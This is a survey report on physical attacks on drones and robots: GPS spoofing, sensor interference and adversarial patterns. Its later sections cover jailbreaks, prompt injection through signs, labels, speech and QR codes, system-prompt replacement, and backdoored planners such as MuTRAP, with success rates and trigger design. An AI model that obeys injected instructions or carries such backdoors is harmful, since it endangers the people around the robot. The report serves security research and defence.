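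Recent work on drone autopilots examines what happens after the receiver accepts a spoofed signal. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) describes an attack on a simulated PX4 drone. The attacker fed false positions directly into the link between the simulated sensors and the autopilot, and could move the estimated latitude by 0.0003 degrees every three seconds, or about 11 metres per second. This is over 200 times the drift in the stealth simulation described earlier. But the test involved no radio, so it skipped the hardest part of the attack. The attacker also had to keep predicting the autopilot's internal estimate.

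*PX4 autopilot hijacking strategy* (Suh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a related weakness. PX4's filter compares satellite data with the inertial sensors, so at first the drone keeps to its route despite the spoofing. Each time the filter resets, though, the flight controller tries to return the drone to its planned path as quickly as possible. If the new estimate is false, the drone moves fast in the wrong direction.

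Drone swarms are more sensitive to small GPS errors than single drones are. According to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), most defences ignore offsets below 10 metres because they look like ordinary GPS error, and a single drone can usually fly safely despite them. In a swarm, each drone reacts to its neighbours, so the same offset in one drone can lead others to collide.

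An attacker who wants to move the whole swarm needs more equipment. In *GNSS-WASP*, Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues (2025) propose using at least four synchronised transmitters, each on the line between the target area and the satellite it imitates. Receivers anywhere in the area then shift together and keep their formation. With two commercial receivers about 10 metres apart and a kilometre from the centre of the area, the attack distorted the distance between them by 0.97 metres on average, an error that is hard to tell from normal noise.

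Tibaldo and colleagues connected the transmitters to the receivers by cable. A real attack would require drones to carry the transmitters, hold their positions in the wind and keep their clocks synchronised to within billionths of a second. With the clocks synchronised, the false position was about 2 metres from the intended one, but the error grew to 49 metres when the clocks drifted apart. Even in the laboratory, the heat of a warm summer day made it hard to run the test properly.

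*Distributed Multi-Antenna GPS Spoofing Attack using Off-the-Shelf Devices* addresses the timing problem with cheap hobbyist radios and single-board computers that continually correct their clocks. In a shielded room, the system moved the reported positions of phones and commercial receivers to false locations with an average error of 30 metres. It also evaded detectors that check the direction a signal comes from.

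The swarm can still check whether the direction of each transmitter differs from drone to drone. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* simulated a swarm of 16 drones in straight flight, which used this difference to detect GNSS-WASP in 13–60% of ten-second windows. Tibaldo and colleagues' earlier check detected it in at most 5%.

### Sound, light and radio interference

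Other sensors are vulnerable to attack because they respond to more than the quantity they are meant to measure. Most of the best-documented experiments on them date from before 2025.

A small gyroscope contains a vibrating mass that shifts sideways when the drone rotates. Sound at the right pitch makes the mass resonate, and the sensor registers a rotation that is not happening. Son, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, played sound at 15 types of gyroscope through a consumer speaker and found that seven resonated. They then tested two drones with vulnerable sensors. One lost control and crashed in all 20 trials, and the other stayed in the air. The experiment showed that the mechanism works, but it is weaker evidence for a usable weapon because the speaker was only about 10 centimetres from the sensor. Sound weakens quickly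 with distance, and a moving drone is harder to target.

Many drones hold their position with an optical-flow sensor, a downward-facing camera that estimates the drone's motion from how the ground appears to move. If an attacker moves a pattern of light across the ground, the sensor can register the pattern's motion as the drone's own, and the autopilot compensates by following the pattern. Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this attack in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*. The light has to stand out against the ground, so bright sunlight and textured surfaces make the attack harder.

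Lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses. An attacker can fire a laser at the sensor with a chosen delay to mimic echoes from an object that does not exist. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) found that random false echoes did not fool a self-driving car's object detector, because they did not look enough like a vehicle. When they optimised the pattern of echoes against the detector, it reported an obstacle just ahead in about 75% of attempts. In a driving simulation, the false obstacle made the car brake.

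Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms* that a chance reflection can trigger the same failure as a hostile laser pulse. An investigator who finds a phantom obstacle in a robot's log therefore still has to determine whether an attack caused it.

Strong radio waves can corrupt the electrical signals that a drone's inertial sensors send to its flight controller, without disturbing the sensors themselves. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels*, found that each control board had a frequency at which this worked especially well, whichever sensor they attached to it. At that frequency, the interference disabled real drones instantly. Unlike the sound attack, it did not need to be adapted to each model of gyroscope, and plastic shielding that muffles sound would not stop it. However, it only makes the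 drone fall and does not let the attacker steer it.

### A printed umbrella and a tracking drone

The newest detailed closed-loop test of learned vision concerns drones that follow a person. These drones use a neural network to draw a box around the person in each camera image. The drone interprets a shrinking box as the person walking away, and flies closer until the box returns to its original size.

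*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used this behaviour to pull drones closer. The attacker opens an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the network draw too small a box. For example, if the network always reports half the person's true height, the drone has to halve its distance before the box reaches the expected size. The team optimised the pattern over a whole approach so that it keeps working as the umbrella fills more of the image.

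They first tested the pattern on recorded video, using four tracking networks and nearly 13,600 evaluation frames of four people in several outdoor settings. For each frame, they checked whether the box had shrunk enough and lay inside the umbrella, and whether the network was still confident. They averaged the results over a range of thresholds. The pattern scored 53.6%, compared with 36.0% for an umbrella carrying a photograph of the person.

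The team then built a complete tracking drone and flew it against printed umbrellas designed for its network. The attack succeeded in all of these flights, meaning that the drone came within a chosen distance, such as 9 metres for a net gun or half a metre for a direct hit.

Finally, the team tried the attack on three commercial drones without access to their software. UC Irvine (2026), the team's university, identifies the drones as the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, and reports that the umbrella drew them close enough to catch with a net gun or made them crash. The team informed both manufacturers.

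Earlier attacks on tracking tried to make the drone lose its target, but the operator could then select the person again. Pulling the drone in has a more lasting effect because the attacker captures it. It also brings the drone into range of other attacks, such as those that use sound or projected light. Someone being followed by a stalker's drone could use the umbrella in self-defence, and a smuggler could use it to capture a border patrol's drone.

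### Taxiing, landing and collision avoidance

Larger aircraft have undergone fewer realistic tests. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) studied a simulated aircraft that used a camera and a neural network to stay on course while taxiing. They searched for and found the most likely sequences of small image disturbances that would lead to a failure. The search looked for failures over the whole taxi run and ignored isolated errors. However, the researchers altered only the digital image and did not have to reproduce the disturbances on a real taxiway.

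A camera that guides an aircraft to its landing pad has much the same weakness as one that guides it along a taxiway. In *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility*, Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues (2026) list glare, deceptive lighting and printed patches that hide other aircraft among the threats to the cameras of future air taxis. They do not report how often any of these possible attacks would divert a landing.

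The evidence is better for collision avoidance, at least for small drones. Some carry a stereo camera, which estimates distance by comparing the views from two lenses. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2022) shone two lights at such a camera so that it matched bright spots in the two images and calculated the distance to an object that was not there. A commercial drone in flight stopped suddenly or drifted away from the false obstacle. The false obstacles appeared up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres away in daylight.

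Airliners instead use a collision-avoidance system that exchanges radio messages with nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if two paths converge. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe how forged messages could create a ghost aircraft and trigger an unnecessary manoeuvre. They also warn that repeated false alarms could lead pilots to distrust the system. An aircraft that follows such instructions automatically would have no pilot who might look out of the window first. The record of incidents, later in this report, covers interference with real airline traffic.

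### How well laboratory results carry over

Critics usually object that the attackers in these experiments have advantages they would lack outside an experiment. They often know the exact model they are attacking, choose the background and lighting, and can repeat the test until the equipment works. The Texas team attacked its own drone, which hovered at a known spot with a safety pilot present.

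The umbrella experiment offers the best evidence on attacks against models the attacker does not know, and it seems at first to support the objection. When Xie and colleagues tested a pattern designed for one tracking network on another, the average score fell to 4.0%. A version without the optimisation for a continuous approach looked more like a standing person and scored 13.1%. An attacker who does not know the network therefore has to give up some of the pulling effect for a pattern that works more widely.

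Yet the attack worked on three commercial drones whose networks the team had not seen. An attack can score low and still succeed in flight because the scoring is strict. A pattern that shrinks the box to half its size fails about half of the thresholds, but can still bring the drone to half its original distance. A low score on video is therefore weak evidence that the drone is safe. The three successes do not show what share of other drones the umbrella would affect.

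Attackers can sometimes learn the model. If the drone is mass-produced, they can buy one of the same type and take its software apart. A custom-built machine offers more protection, but the secrecy lasts only until someone obtains a copy.

New people and places affected the pattern's score less than new networks did. The pattern scored 61.8% in places that had not appeared in its training videos, 56.6% on new people, and 34.0% when both were new, which was well above the 12.6% for a photograph.

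The effect of distance and angle is harder to judge. The team mainly considered drones within 20 metres, the usual range for following a person. They designed the pattern to allow for the umbrella pointing up to 5 degrees away from the camera and turning by up to 20 degrees. A person who notices the drone can aim the umbrella at it, but the method is of little use against a drone watching from 100 metres up.

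Weather and light affect each attack differently. UC Irvine reports that the umbrella works in varied conditions, and *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026) describes about a year of experiments in various outdoor settings. Neither gives a success rate for rain or dusk. The printed pattern needs enough light for the camera to see it, while projected light works best in the dark. *DoubleStar* reports a shorter range for its projected-light attack in daytime.

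A machine's motion can weaken an attack or worsen its effects. A moving drone sees a patch only briefly and from changing angles, which is why many patches that work in photographs fail in flight. Xie and colleagues note that earlier researchers used letter-size paper, which a drone can barely see from the air, or television screens, which are hard to carry to the scene. But a small error can also grow once the machine acts on it. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues argue that static benchmarks rarely capture such effects, because one component's mistake becomes the next component's input. Laboratory tests on single images can therefore overstate or understate the danger, and a closed-loop test is needed to determine which.

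### Equipment and skill

| Attack | Where it worked | Equipment | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple satellite spoofing | Open air, shielded rooms | Under $100, as *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (2022) estimates | Existing software |
| Aligned satellite takeover (Shepard and colleagues) | In flight, 620 m | $1,000–2,000 of hardware | Years of software work, and the drone's position to within metres |
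| Spoofing a whole area (Tibaldo and colleagues) | Receivers on a cable | At least four synchronised transmitters | Extremely precise timing, and the targets' rough location |
| Sound against a gyroscope (Son and colleagues) | In flight, about 10 cm | A speaker | The sensor's resonant frequency |
| Interference with sensor wiring (Jang and colleagues) | Real drones | A radio transmitter | The control board's weak frequency |
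| False lidar echoes (Cao and colleagues) | Sensor in a laboratory, driving in simulation | A laser and timing electronics | Knowledge of the object detector |
| Light against a stereo camera (Zhou and colleagues) | In flight, up to 8 m by day and 15 m at night | Two light sources | Accurate aim |
| Printed umbrella (Xie and colleagues) | In flight, mainly within 20 m | An umbrella | A pattern designed for the tracking network or a similar one |

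The price of the hardware does not reliably indicate how difficult spoofing is. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build a spoofer like theirs from scratch with a year of dedicated work. Since then, free signal-generating software and cheap programmable radios have removed much of that work. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) describes an attempt at the gradual takeover with a hobbyist radio and open-source software, aimed at a commercial unit for connected cars. Controlling a drone precisely in flight is harder, because the attacker must also track the drone and react to it, and no downloadable software provides that ability.

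To design the umbrella, a specialist has to collect videos, obtain a suitable network and optimise the pattern, but the user only has to open the umbrella and point it at the drone. Once one working pattern is available, people with no technical knowledge can use this kind of attack.

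## Experiments on robots controlled by language models

The printed umbrella worked because a neural network estimated a person's size incorrectly. A robot controlled by a language model can fail even when it perceives everything correctly, because it may follow instructions that a stranger put in front of it.

### How words and images become movement

A language model produces text, so other software has to convert that text into movement. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes how the company connected one of Google's robot models to its four-legged robot, Spot. Engineers wrote short scripts, called tools, that translate the model's output into calls to Spot's control software. They limited the model to moving between locations, taking pictures, and identifying, grasping and placing objects. They also had to describe each tool to the model in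 detail, because an instruction as brief as "take a picture" did not produce the behaviour they expected.

A short list of tools limits what a misled model can do, but some harmful actions remain possible because the tool that picks up a spoon can also pick up a knife.

Each time the model chooses an action, the software gives it the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and sensor data. The model processes all of this together. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) explain in *CHAI* that a vision-language model converts images and text into the same internal form before its language component processes them. Words painted on a wall can therefore influence the output in much the same way as words the user typed.

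Developers can label where each piece of text came from and train the model to give the owner's text priority. This makes the model more likely to ignore a stranger's instructions, but does not guarantee it. A language model has no equivalent of the fixed check that an operating system runs on the account behind each command.

Attackers can exploit this design in four ways:

| Mechanism | Who carries it out | What the attacker changes | What comes under attack |
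|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The wording of a request | The model |
| Prompt injection | Someone who can reach the robot's surroundings or inputs | Text, speech or images the robot takes in | The model |
| Configuration tampering | Someone who can reach the settings | The system prompt or other settings | The software around the model |
| Backdoor | Someone involved in training or supply | Training data or trained parameters | The model, before delivery |

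### Jailbreaks by the user

In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania released RoboPAIR, a program that automatically searches for wordings that make a robot's language model do something it should refuse. They tried it on three systems:

- **Dolphins**, a self-driving language model from NVIDIA, with full access to its code.
- **Jackal**, a wheeled research robot with a GPT-4o planner, with partial knowledge of the design.
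- **Go2**, a robot dog from the Chinese firm Unitree that used GPT-3.5, with access only to prompts and replies.

Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* reports that RoboPAIR subverted all three systems, and that the manufacturers did not reply to requests for comment. Success rates often reached 100%, but *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) points out that the RoboPAIR tests used samples of only five. The language models involved are also several generations old.

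In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) describes finding the same weakness in tests with US colleagues. The robots' models refused openly malicious requests but complied when the team presented them as fiction. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds of people as the best places for an explosive device.

Someone who can give a robot orders can often also steer it by remote control, so a jailbreak may add little except planning, which lets the user name a goal and leave the robot to work out the steps. Jailbreaks matter more for robots that take requests from the public, where the person speaking is not the owner. They also matter for robots in dangerous roles. Robey notes in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog* that police forces and armies already use the Go2.

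### Misleading signs for drones and cars

CHAI is a method for designing signs that mislead a robot's vision-language model. Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the robot's task and system prompt and can send the model test images, but cannot see the model's weights or touch the robot.

In the method's first stage, another language model proposes short phrases, tries them on the target model and uses the failures to suggest better ones. In the second, an optimiser chooses among the best phrases and adjusts the colours of the lettering and background. The attacker cannot know exactly what the camera will see, so the optimiser looks for one sign that works across many images.

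The team tested the signs on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model that can run on a robot's own hardware. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows use images the team had not used to design the signs.

| Task and attacker's aim | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
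| Emergency landing: choose the unsafe roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Search from the air: mistake a civilian car for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving: take the wrong action at a crossing | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small real car: drive on, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small real car: drive on, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

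GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than InternVL without a sign and more with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better text recognition, which would mean that a useful ability also makes the attack easier. The sign affected InternVL less, but the model often failed without it. In the driving task, InternVL gave the dangerous answer a third of the time with no sign present, and the sign added only 18 percentage points.

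Many signs failed. In two examples, GPT-4o correctly told a car to stop for pedestrians although someone was holding up a sign telling it to go. One of those signs worked after the team changed its colours. The words generally matter more than the appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase succeeded 6% of the time even with optimised colours, while good phrases in plain colours succeeded 26% of the time and the full method 73%. (The university's own summary, UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, gives 68% for drone landing. It also says that the team would present the work at the IEEE's 2026 conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.)

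A sign designed for a single landing image did better on that image, at 84%, but fell to 48% on new images. An attacker who tests a sign from only one viewpoint could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

Most of these figures are based on a model's answers to separate images. Even the percentages for the real car come from photographs taken with its camera, not from counts of collisions. The team also ran one closed-loop test in a drone simulator. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed among the debris on the other roof in 92% of runs when a sign there declared that roof safe.

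The model's written explanations show that the attack works by leading it to give the sign more weight than a hazard it has identified. In the car experiment, GPT-4o's output mentioned the obstacle and the risk of hitting it, then cited the sign as evidence that driving on was safe.

A person might also believe a sign on a roof. Some of these signs contain a false statement but no command, so a filter that blocks commands would miss them. A robot in a public place also cannot ignore all written instructions, since road workers use signs to direct traffic. Burbano and colleagues argue that accepting instructions only from authenticated people could work in a household, but not on a street or in a disaster area. They conclude that the robot must judge whether an instruction makes sense given its mission and surroundings.

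### A hundred runs on each model

Dorzhiev's RIPA experiments test prompt injection with more repetition. A simulated wheeled robot running ROS 2 reads a label on an object, and a language model converts the text into a movement. The label directs the robot to zone A, and the attacker adds text intended to send it to zone B. Dorzhiev tried three kinds of added text. The first is an explicit instruction to disregard earlier instructions. The other two imitate a system message or the markers that separate instructions from other text.

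| Model | Parameters | Open override | Imitation system message | Imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

All five models went to zone A every time when the label contained no attack. Size did not protect the 70-billion-parameter model, which failed every test, while two much smaller models completely resisted the open override. Dorzhiev suggests that training taught these two to recognise familiar attack phrases, which would explain why the imitations still worked, but did not test this. Most size classes had only one model, so the results cannot show whether size helps in general.

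In calculating the 61% success rate for attacks on DeepSeek, Dorzhiev counted 15 of the 100 runs as failed attacks because the model's reply arrived too late. The model resisted in only about 24 runs.

Most of the other results are exactly 0% or 100% because Dorzhiev set the models to choose the most likely next word each time, so the same label nearly always produces the same answer. A hundred runs show how reliably one text works on one model. Wording the attack differently in each run would better measure the model's general resistance.

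The test also gives the attacker an unusual advantage. The robot is meant to take its orders from labels, so an attacker who can replace a label could simply write a different destination on it. The result is more relevant to attackers who can add text but not remove the original, and to robots that read labels only for information.

Dorzhiev also compared three routes into the robot:

- **Camera.** Text-recognition software correctly read the attack text in all the test images, including a blurred one. These were computer-generated pictures of text, with none of the glare or awkward angles of a real room.
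- **Microphone.** Synthetic speech succeeded in 30 of 30 runs for two of the texts and 29 of 30 for the third, all on DeepSeek. The one failure was a late reply. Speech recognition badly garbled the imitation markers, getting about 92% of the words wrong by the standard measure, but the destination survived. The garbled version even worked more often than the written one.
- **Lidar.** False distance readings made the robot turn or stop in all 90 runs, again on DeepSeek. In one variant, the robot stopped although the way ahead was clear, because the other seven of its eight sectors falsely showed obstacles.

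In the lidar test, the attacker sent false readings through the robot's unauthenticated middleware rather than using a laser. The same access would have been enough to drive the motors directly. A robot should stop for apparent obstacles, so the more useful finding is that neither the model nor the software around it checked the readings against other evidence. An attacker might prefer sending false readings because the logs would show a robot responding sensibly to obstacles, whereas a forged motor command might stand out.

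### Replacing a robot's instructions

The Reachy Mini Lite is a small social robot with a camera, microphones and a moving head. Its language model runs in the cloud, and a program on the owner's PC stores the robot's "personality", which includes the system prompt. The owner can start this program with a settings page that opens in a browser.

Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, first tried to manipulate the model itself with 11 prompts. These included attempts to extract its instructions, bypass its safety rules and claim a false identity. None succeeded. The researchers then used the settings page, which required no password, to replace the robot's personality. This worked both times, once from the PC and once from another device on the same Wi-Fi network. The robot began answering in French after one attack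 and in Spanish after the other. The change took less than two seconds and survived a restart.

In these two attacks, the model correctly followed its system prompt, which the attacker had written. Better training against prompt injection would therefore not have helped, but a password on the settings page would have.

The 11 failed prompts are weak evidence that the model is secure. Even if they were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 24%. Akingbola and colleagues describe the test as a limited manual check. One of the 11 prompts did lead the model to store a false claim of administrator authority in the robot's long-term memory, although the team saw no unauthorised behaviour in that session.

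They also found that the memory tool's description instructs the model not to save sensitive data, but the storage code does not enforce this rule. When the team called the storage function directly, it accepted all four test items, including a Wi-Fi password and a health diagnosis.

Some Wi-Fi networks stop devices from contacting each other, which would block the attack from a neighbouring device. A malicious web page can also save a hostile personality on the robot if someone on the network opens the page, but in the test the page could not activate that personality. The team suggests that an attacker could spy through the robot's camera or use the robot to manipulate the people around it, but did not test either.

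The team looked at 59 public code repositories to see whether the flaw was common. Only 12 contained actual robot applications, and one of those later disappeared. Ten of the remaining 11 let anyone change the robot's state without logging in. These were hobby and student projects, so the figure does not show how many commercial robots have the problem.

### A robot dog and a toy knife

At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, a group called BT6 demonstrated prompt injection on a real Unitree Go2. Antipov (2026) writes in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, a Russian news report, that the group controlled the robot with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0 and attacked it only through its camera and microphone. Phrases spoken nearby made the robot behave more aggressively. Its behaviour also changed noticeably after it read a QR code containing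 an instruction to find a particular person, run up and jump.

BT6 describes three possible effects of such an attack. The robot may move in ways that conflict with its original task, start taking orders from the attacker, or ignore or delay the operator's later commands. The last is especially dangerous if the operator relies on a spoken command to stop the robot.

These demonstrations attacked the model. BT6 also found flaws in the software around the model, including several in the Go2's firmware that let an attacker run code over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Attackers can combine the two kinds of weakness. Speakers at a Chaos Computer Club event showed how one spoken sentence could lead to root access on a Unitree humanoid.

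The knife test instead attacked a robot through a backdoor. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), accepted for the 2026 robotics conference IROS, describes an attack on robots that share a language model on a central server. Each robot adapts the model to its own work with a soft prompt, a small set of trained parameters. The attacker supplies poisoned training data for the soft prompt or controls its training, without altering the shared model. Certain trigger words in a request then make the model write a harmful plan.

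The team tested seven language models with two triggers each. The models produced the full harmful plan for 97.3–100% of requests that contained a trigger, and no harmful steps for at least 99.4% of ordinary requests. In a household simulator, the five models tested did slightly better on average at ordinary tasks with the backdoor than without it, although performance on some individual tasks fell.

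Choosing the trigger words carefully made the backdoor harder to discover by accident. With ten conventionally chosen triggers, unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. The team's optimised triggers reduced this to 2.5%.

Finally, they gave a backdoored planner control of a robot arm on a mobile base. When a request to serve an apple included a trigger word, the arm carried out a plan that ended with a toy knife cutting a toy hand. The paper shows this sequence on one robot and gives no success rate for the physical attack. The success rate near 100% "across various robot models" that Koetsier (2026) reports in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* applies to language models writing plans.

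A staged demonstration like this can show that all the steps of an attack work together at least once. This is valuable because a plan that looks dangerous on a screen may be impossible for a real robot arm to carry out. But the presenters choose the room, the equipment and usually the attempt the audience sees, so the demonstration cannot show how often the attack fails or how much it depends on those choices.

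Repeated trials can show how often an attack works. For example, when Dorzhiev ran the imitation markers on DeepSeek only five times, the attack appeared to work every time. If the true success rate were 61%, about 8% of five-run tests would give that result by chance. Repetition also helps separate an attack's effect from a model's ordinary mistakes, as the InternVL results without signs show.

Repeated trials and demonstrations often cover different parts of an attack. In the knife experiment, the trials measured planning and the demonstration covered movement. The planning success rate is therefore an upper limit on how often the complete attack would succeed, because the arm also has to find and grip the knife.

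### Models that output movements directly

Since a vision-language-action model may never write out a plan, researchers have begun to design attacks that change its movements directly.

*FlowHijack* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor in such models, in simulation and on a real robot arm. It reports that the models tend to respond more strongly to images than to small changes in wording. A trigger word is also impractical if the attacker has to slip it into someone else's request. The triggers are therefore ordinary objects in particular states, such as an upside-down cup in a kitchen or an open drawer near a desk. Anyone could create these triggers by accident, and an inspector would see nothing unusual in the room.

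*SoK* (2026), a review of robot security, lists another backdoor, which exploits the way these models often output a short sequence of movements at once. *HazardArena* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of vision-language-action models, cites FreezeVLA, a 2025 attack that makes the robot stop acting. Stopping can be dangerous if the robot is holding a heavy object over someone, though it is harmless during a task like folding laundry.

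Attackers can also alter the camera image a model receives without changing the model itself. ETH Robotics Club's *Experiment 3*, a student project, optimised a coloured patch to change the movements a model produced. The robot arm was told to pick up an orange, but the simulator recorded it picking up a bottle in 5 of 10 runs. Nobody checked those labels against the videos before publishing them. The patch also covered the bottom third of the image and existed only digitally, so the result is an early sign of a weakness and far from a practical attack on a physical robot.

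### Whether refusing harmful requests makes a robot safe

Developers usually make chatbots safer by training them to refuse harmful requests. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) argues that robots need safeguards that take account of context. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) illustrates this with hot water, which is fine to pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The request can be the same in both cases, so a model that only looks for harmful words would not refuse the dangerous one.

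Several experiments support this. The misleading signs for drones and cars contained nothing that a chatbot would normally refuse to repeat. Liu and colleagues also cite BadRobot, an attack on robots through spoken conversation, as evidence that refusing in words is different from acting safely. The knife test is partly evidence against this, because the harmful plan was written in plain language and a check on its text could have caught it, even though the request looked almost ordinary.

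Robey and colleagues recommend three kinds of protection: explicit safety rules in the system prompt, checks at several stages between the request and the robot's movement, and training data on which actions are safe in which circumstances. The Reachy experiment shows that the rules are not enough on their own, because anyone who can replace the system prompt can delete them.

An older disagreement concerns whether safety should come mainly from the model's training or from separate components. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary* (2026), a position paper that appeared two months before *Beyond alignment*, argues for separate components. Barez, a co-author of *Beyond alignment*, also wants protection that works when the model is wrong, such as an emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Robey and colleagues propose both training and outside checks, so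 the dispute is largely about which to rely on when the other fails.

*Open questions in physical AI safety*, a forum post, distinguishes three senses of "safe", two of which bear on this dispute. One is avoiding collisions and excessive force, a physics problem that existing methods handle well whatever model controls the robot. The other is deciding whether an action suits the situation, such as whether to put a soft toy on a hot stove, which is a newer problem that those methods do not solve.

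A zone that a robot's arms can never enter stays off limits even if a sign misleads the model, but it would also stop a care robot from handing a patient a cup. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) instead uses a vision-language model to work out safety rules from what the robot sees, which could allow it to distinguish a mug from a hand. But the safety model receives its information from the same surroundings as the planner, so a misleading sign might deceive both.

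## Security audits of robots on sale, and counts of known flaws

Most of the experiments described so far used machines or software that researchers had assembled for the purpose. A security audit examines a product as the customer receives it, with the maker's firmware, phone app and cloud service. Auditors mostly find conventional weaknesses, including in robots whose main selling point is a learned component.

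### How an audit works

An auditor usually begins by listing the robot's network services, Bluetooth connections, physical sockets, phone app and links to the maker's servers. The auditor then reads the firmware and the app's code, and often finds passwords left in files, update routines that skip the signature check, and functions that pass outside text to the operating system. The app's code can also reveal every Bluetooth command the robot obeys.

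Cloud permissions are harder to test safely, because a test on the maker's servers can affect other people's robots. One careful method is to buy two robots and check whether credentials from the first can control the second. If they can, the auditor has demonstrated the flaw without touching anyone else's robot.

The auditor then reports the flaws privately, gives the maker time to fix them, and publishes them, often with a CVE number. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a 2019 announcement by the Spanish robot-security firm Alias Robotics, sets a 90-day deadline for new vulnerabilities.

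A successful audit proves that a flaw exists in a particular version of a product under the test conditions, but not that anyone has used it. Audits also often leave the physical consequences untested. *CPExploiter* (Alshammari, Kandula and colleagues) found that 76.3% of studies of network attacks on drones stop once they have confirmed the weakness, without testing whether it can cause meaningful physical harm. An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of security, since the auditor may have run out of time.

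### From IOActive's 2017 audit to 2026

In 2017, Lucas Apa and Cesar Cerrudo of IOActive examined more than a dozen robots from six makers, including SoftBank, UBTECH, Rethink Robotics and Universal Robots. They found nearly 50 vulnerabilities and exploited some on industrial arms designed to work beside people. Apa's 2026 retrospective for IOActive, *From Skynet to AI Agents*, lists the recurring types: network services that required no login, unencrypted communication, and unsigned firmware updates. Universal Robots' arms had another serious flaw in 2026.

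Four of the six makers replied. Two promised repairs and never made them, and one flaw was patched more than a year later. In 2018, IOActive infected SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots with demonstration ransomware, which disrupted their work and disabled the factory reset, so an owner could not wipe the machine. The firm also helped develop a severity score for robots, because the standard one leaves out danger to people nearby. A flaw that lets a stranger move a robot's arm is more dangerous at a shared workbench than behind a locked fence, but the standard base score would be the same for both.

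Apa compares the 2017 results with a 2026 study of a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner, and finds the same types of flaw. The comparison has a limit, because the two samples have no maker in common and the later one contains only consumer products. It cannot show whether SoftBank or Universal Robots improved. It does show newer firms repeating mistakes that the industry had known about for nine years. (IOActive sells security assessments, so it gains from a gloomy conclusion, though anyone with the same robots can check the flaws.)

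### Unitree, the most closely watched maker

Unitree, the Hangzhou maker of the Go2 robot dog, also sells humanoids. Since September 2025, researchers have published at least five sets of findings about them, enough to follow how the company's products and its treatment of researchers have changed.

The first concerned Bluetooth. When an owner sets up a robot, the phone app sends it the Wi-Fi network's name and password. Unitree's software put this text into an operating-system command without checking it, a weakness called command injection. A person nearby could add their own command, which ran with root access when the Wi-Fi service restarted. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists the Go2 and B2 dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected, all of which run firmware from the same codebase.

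The researchers described the flaw as wormable, meaning that one compromised robot could attack the next one in Bluetooth range without human help. They said they had emailed Unitree several times and that the company showed no meaningful interest, PC Gamer reported. One of them, Andreas Makris, also tried to warn Nottinghamshire police, who were testing a Go2, but got no answer, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

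The second set of findings concerns data the robot sends out without any intruder involved. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics recorded the G1 sending sensor and status readings to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. Alias Robotics' *Insecure Humanoids* calls this data exfiltration and raises the possibility of espionage. A recording of network traffic can show what data leaves a robot, how often and where it goes, but not what the recipient does with it. Routine maintenance data may look much the same as surveillance from the robot's end. Failing to notify the operator is a problem whichever purpose the data serves.

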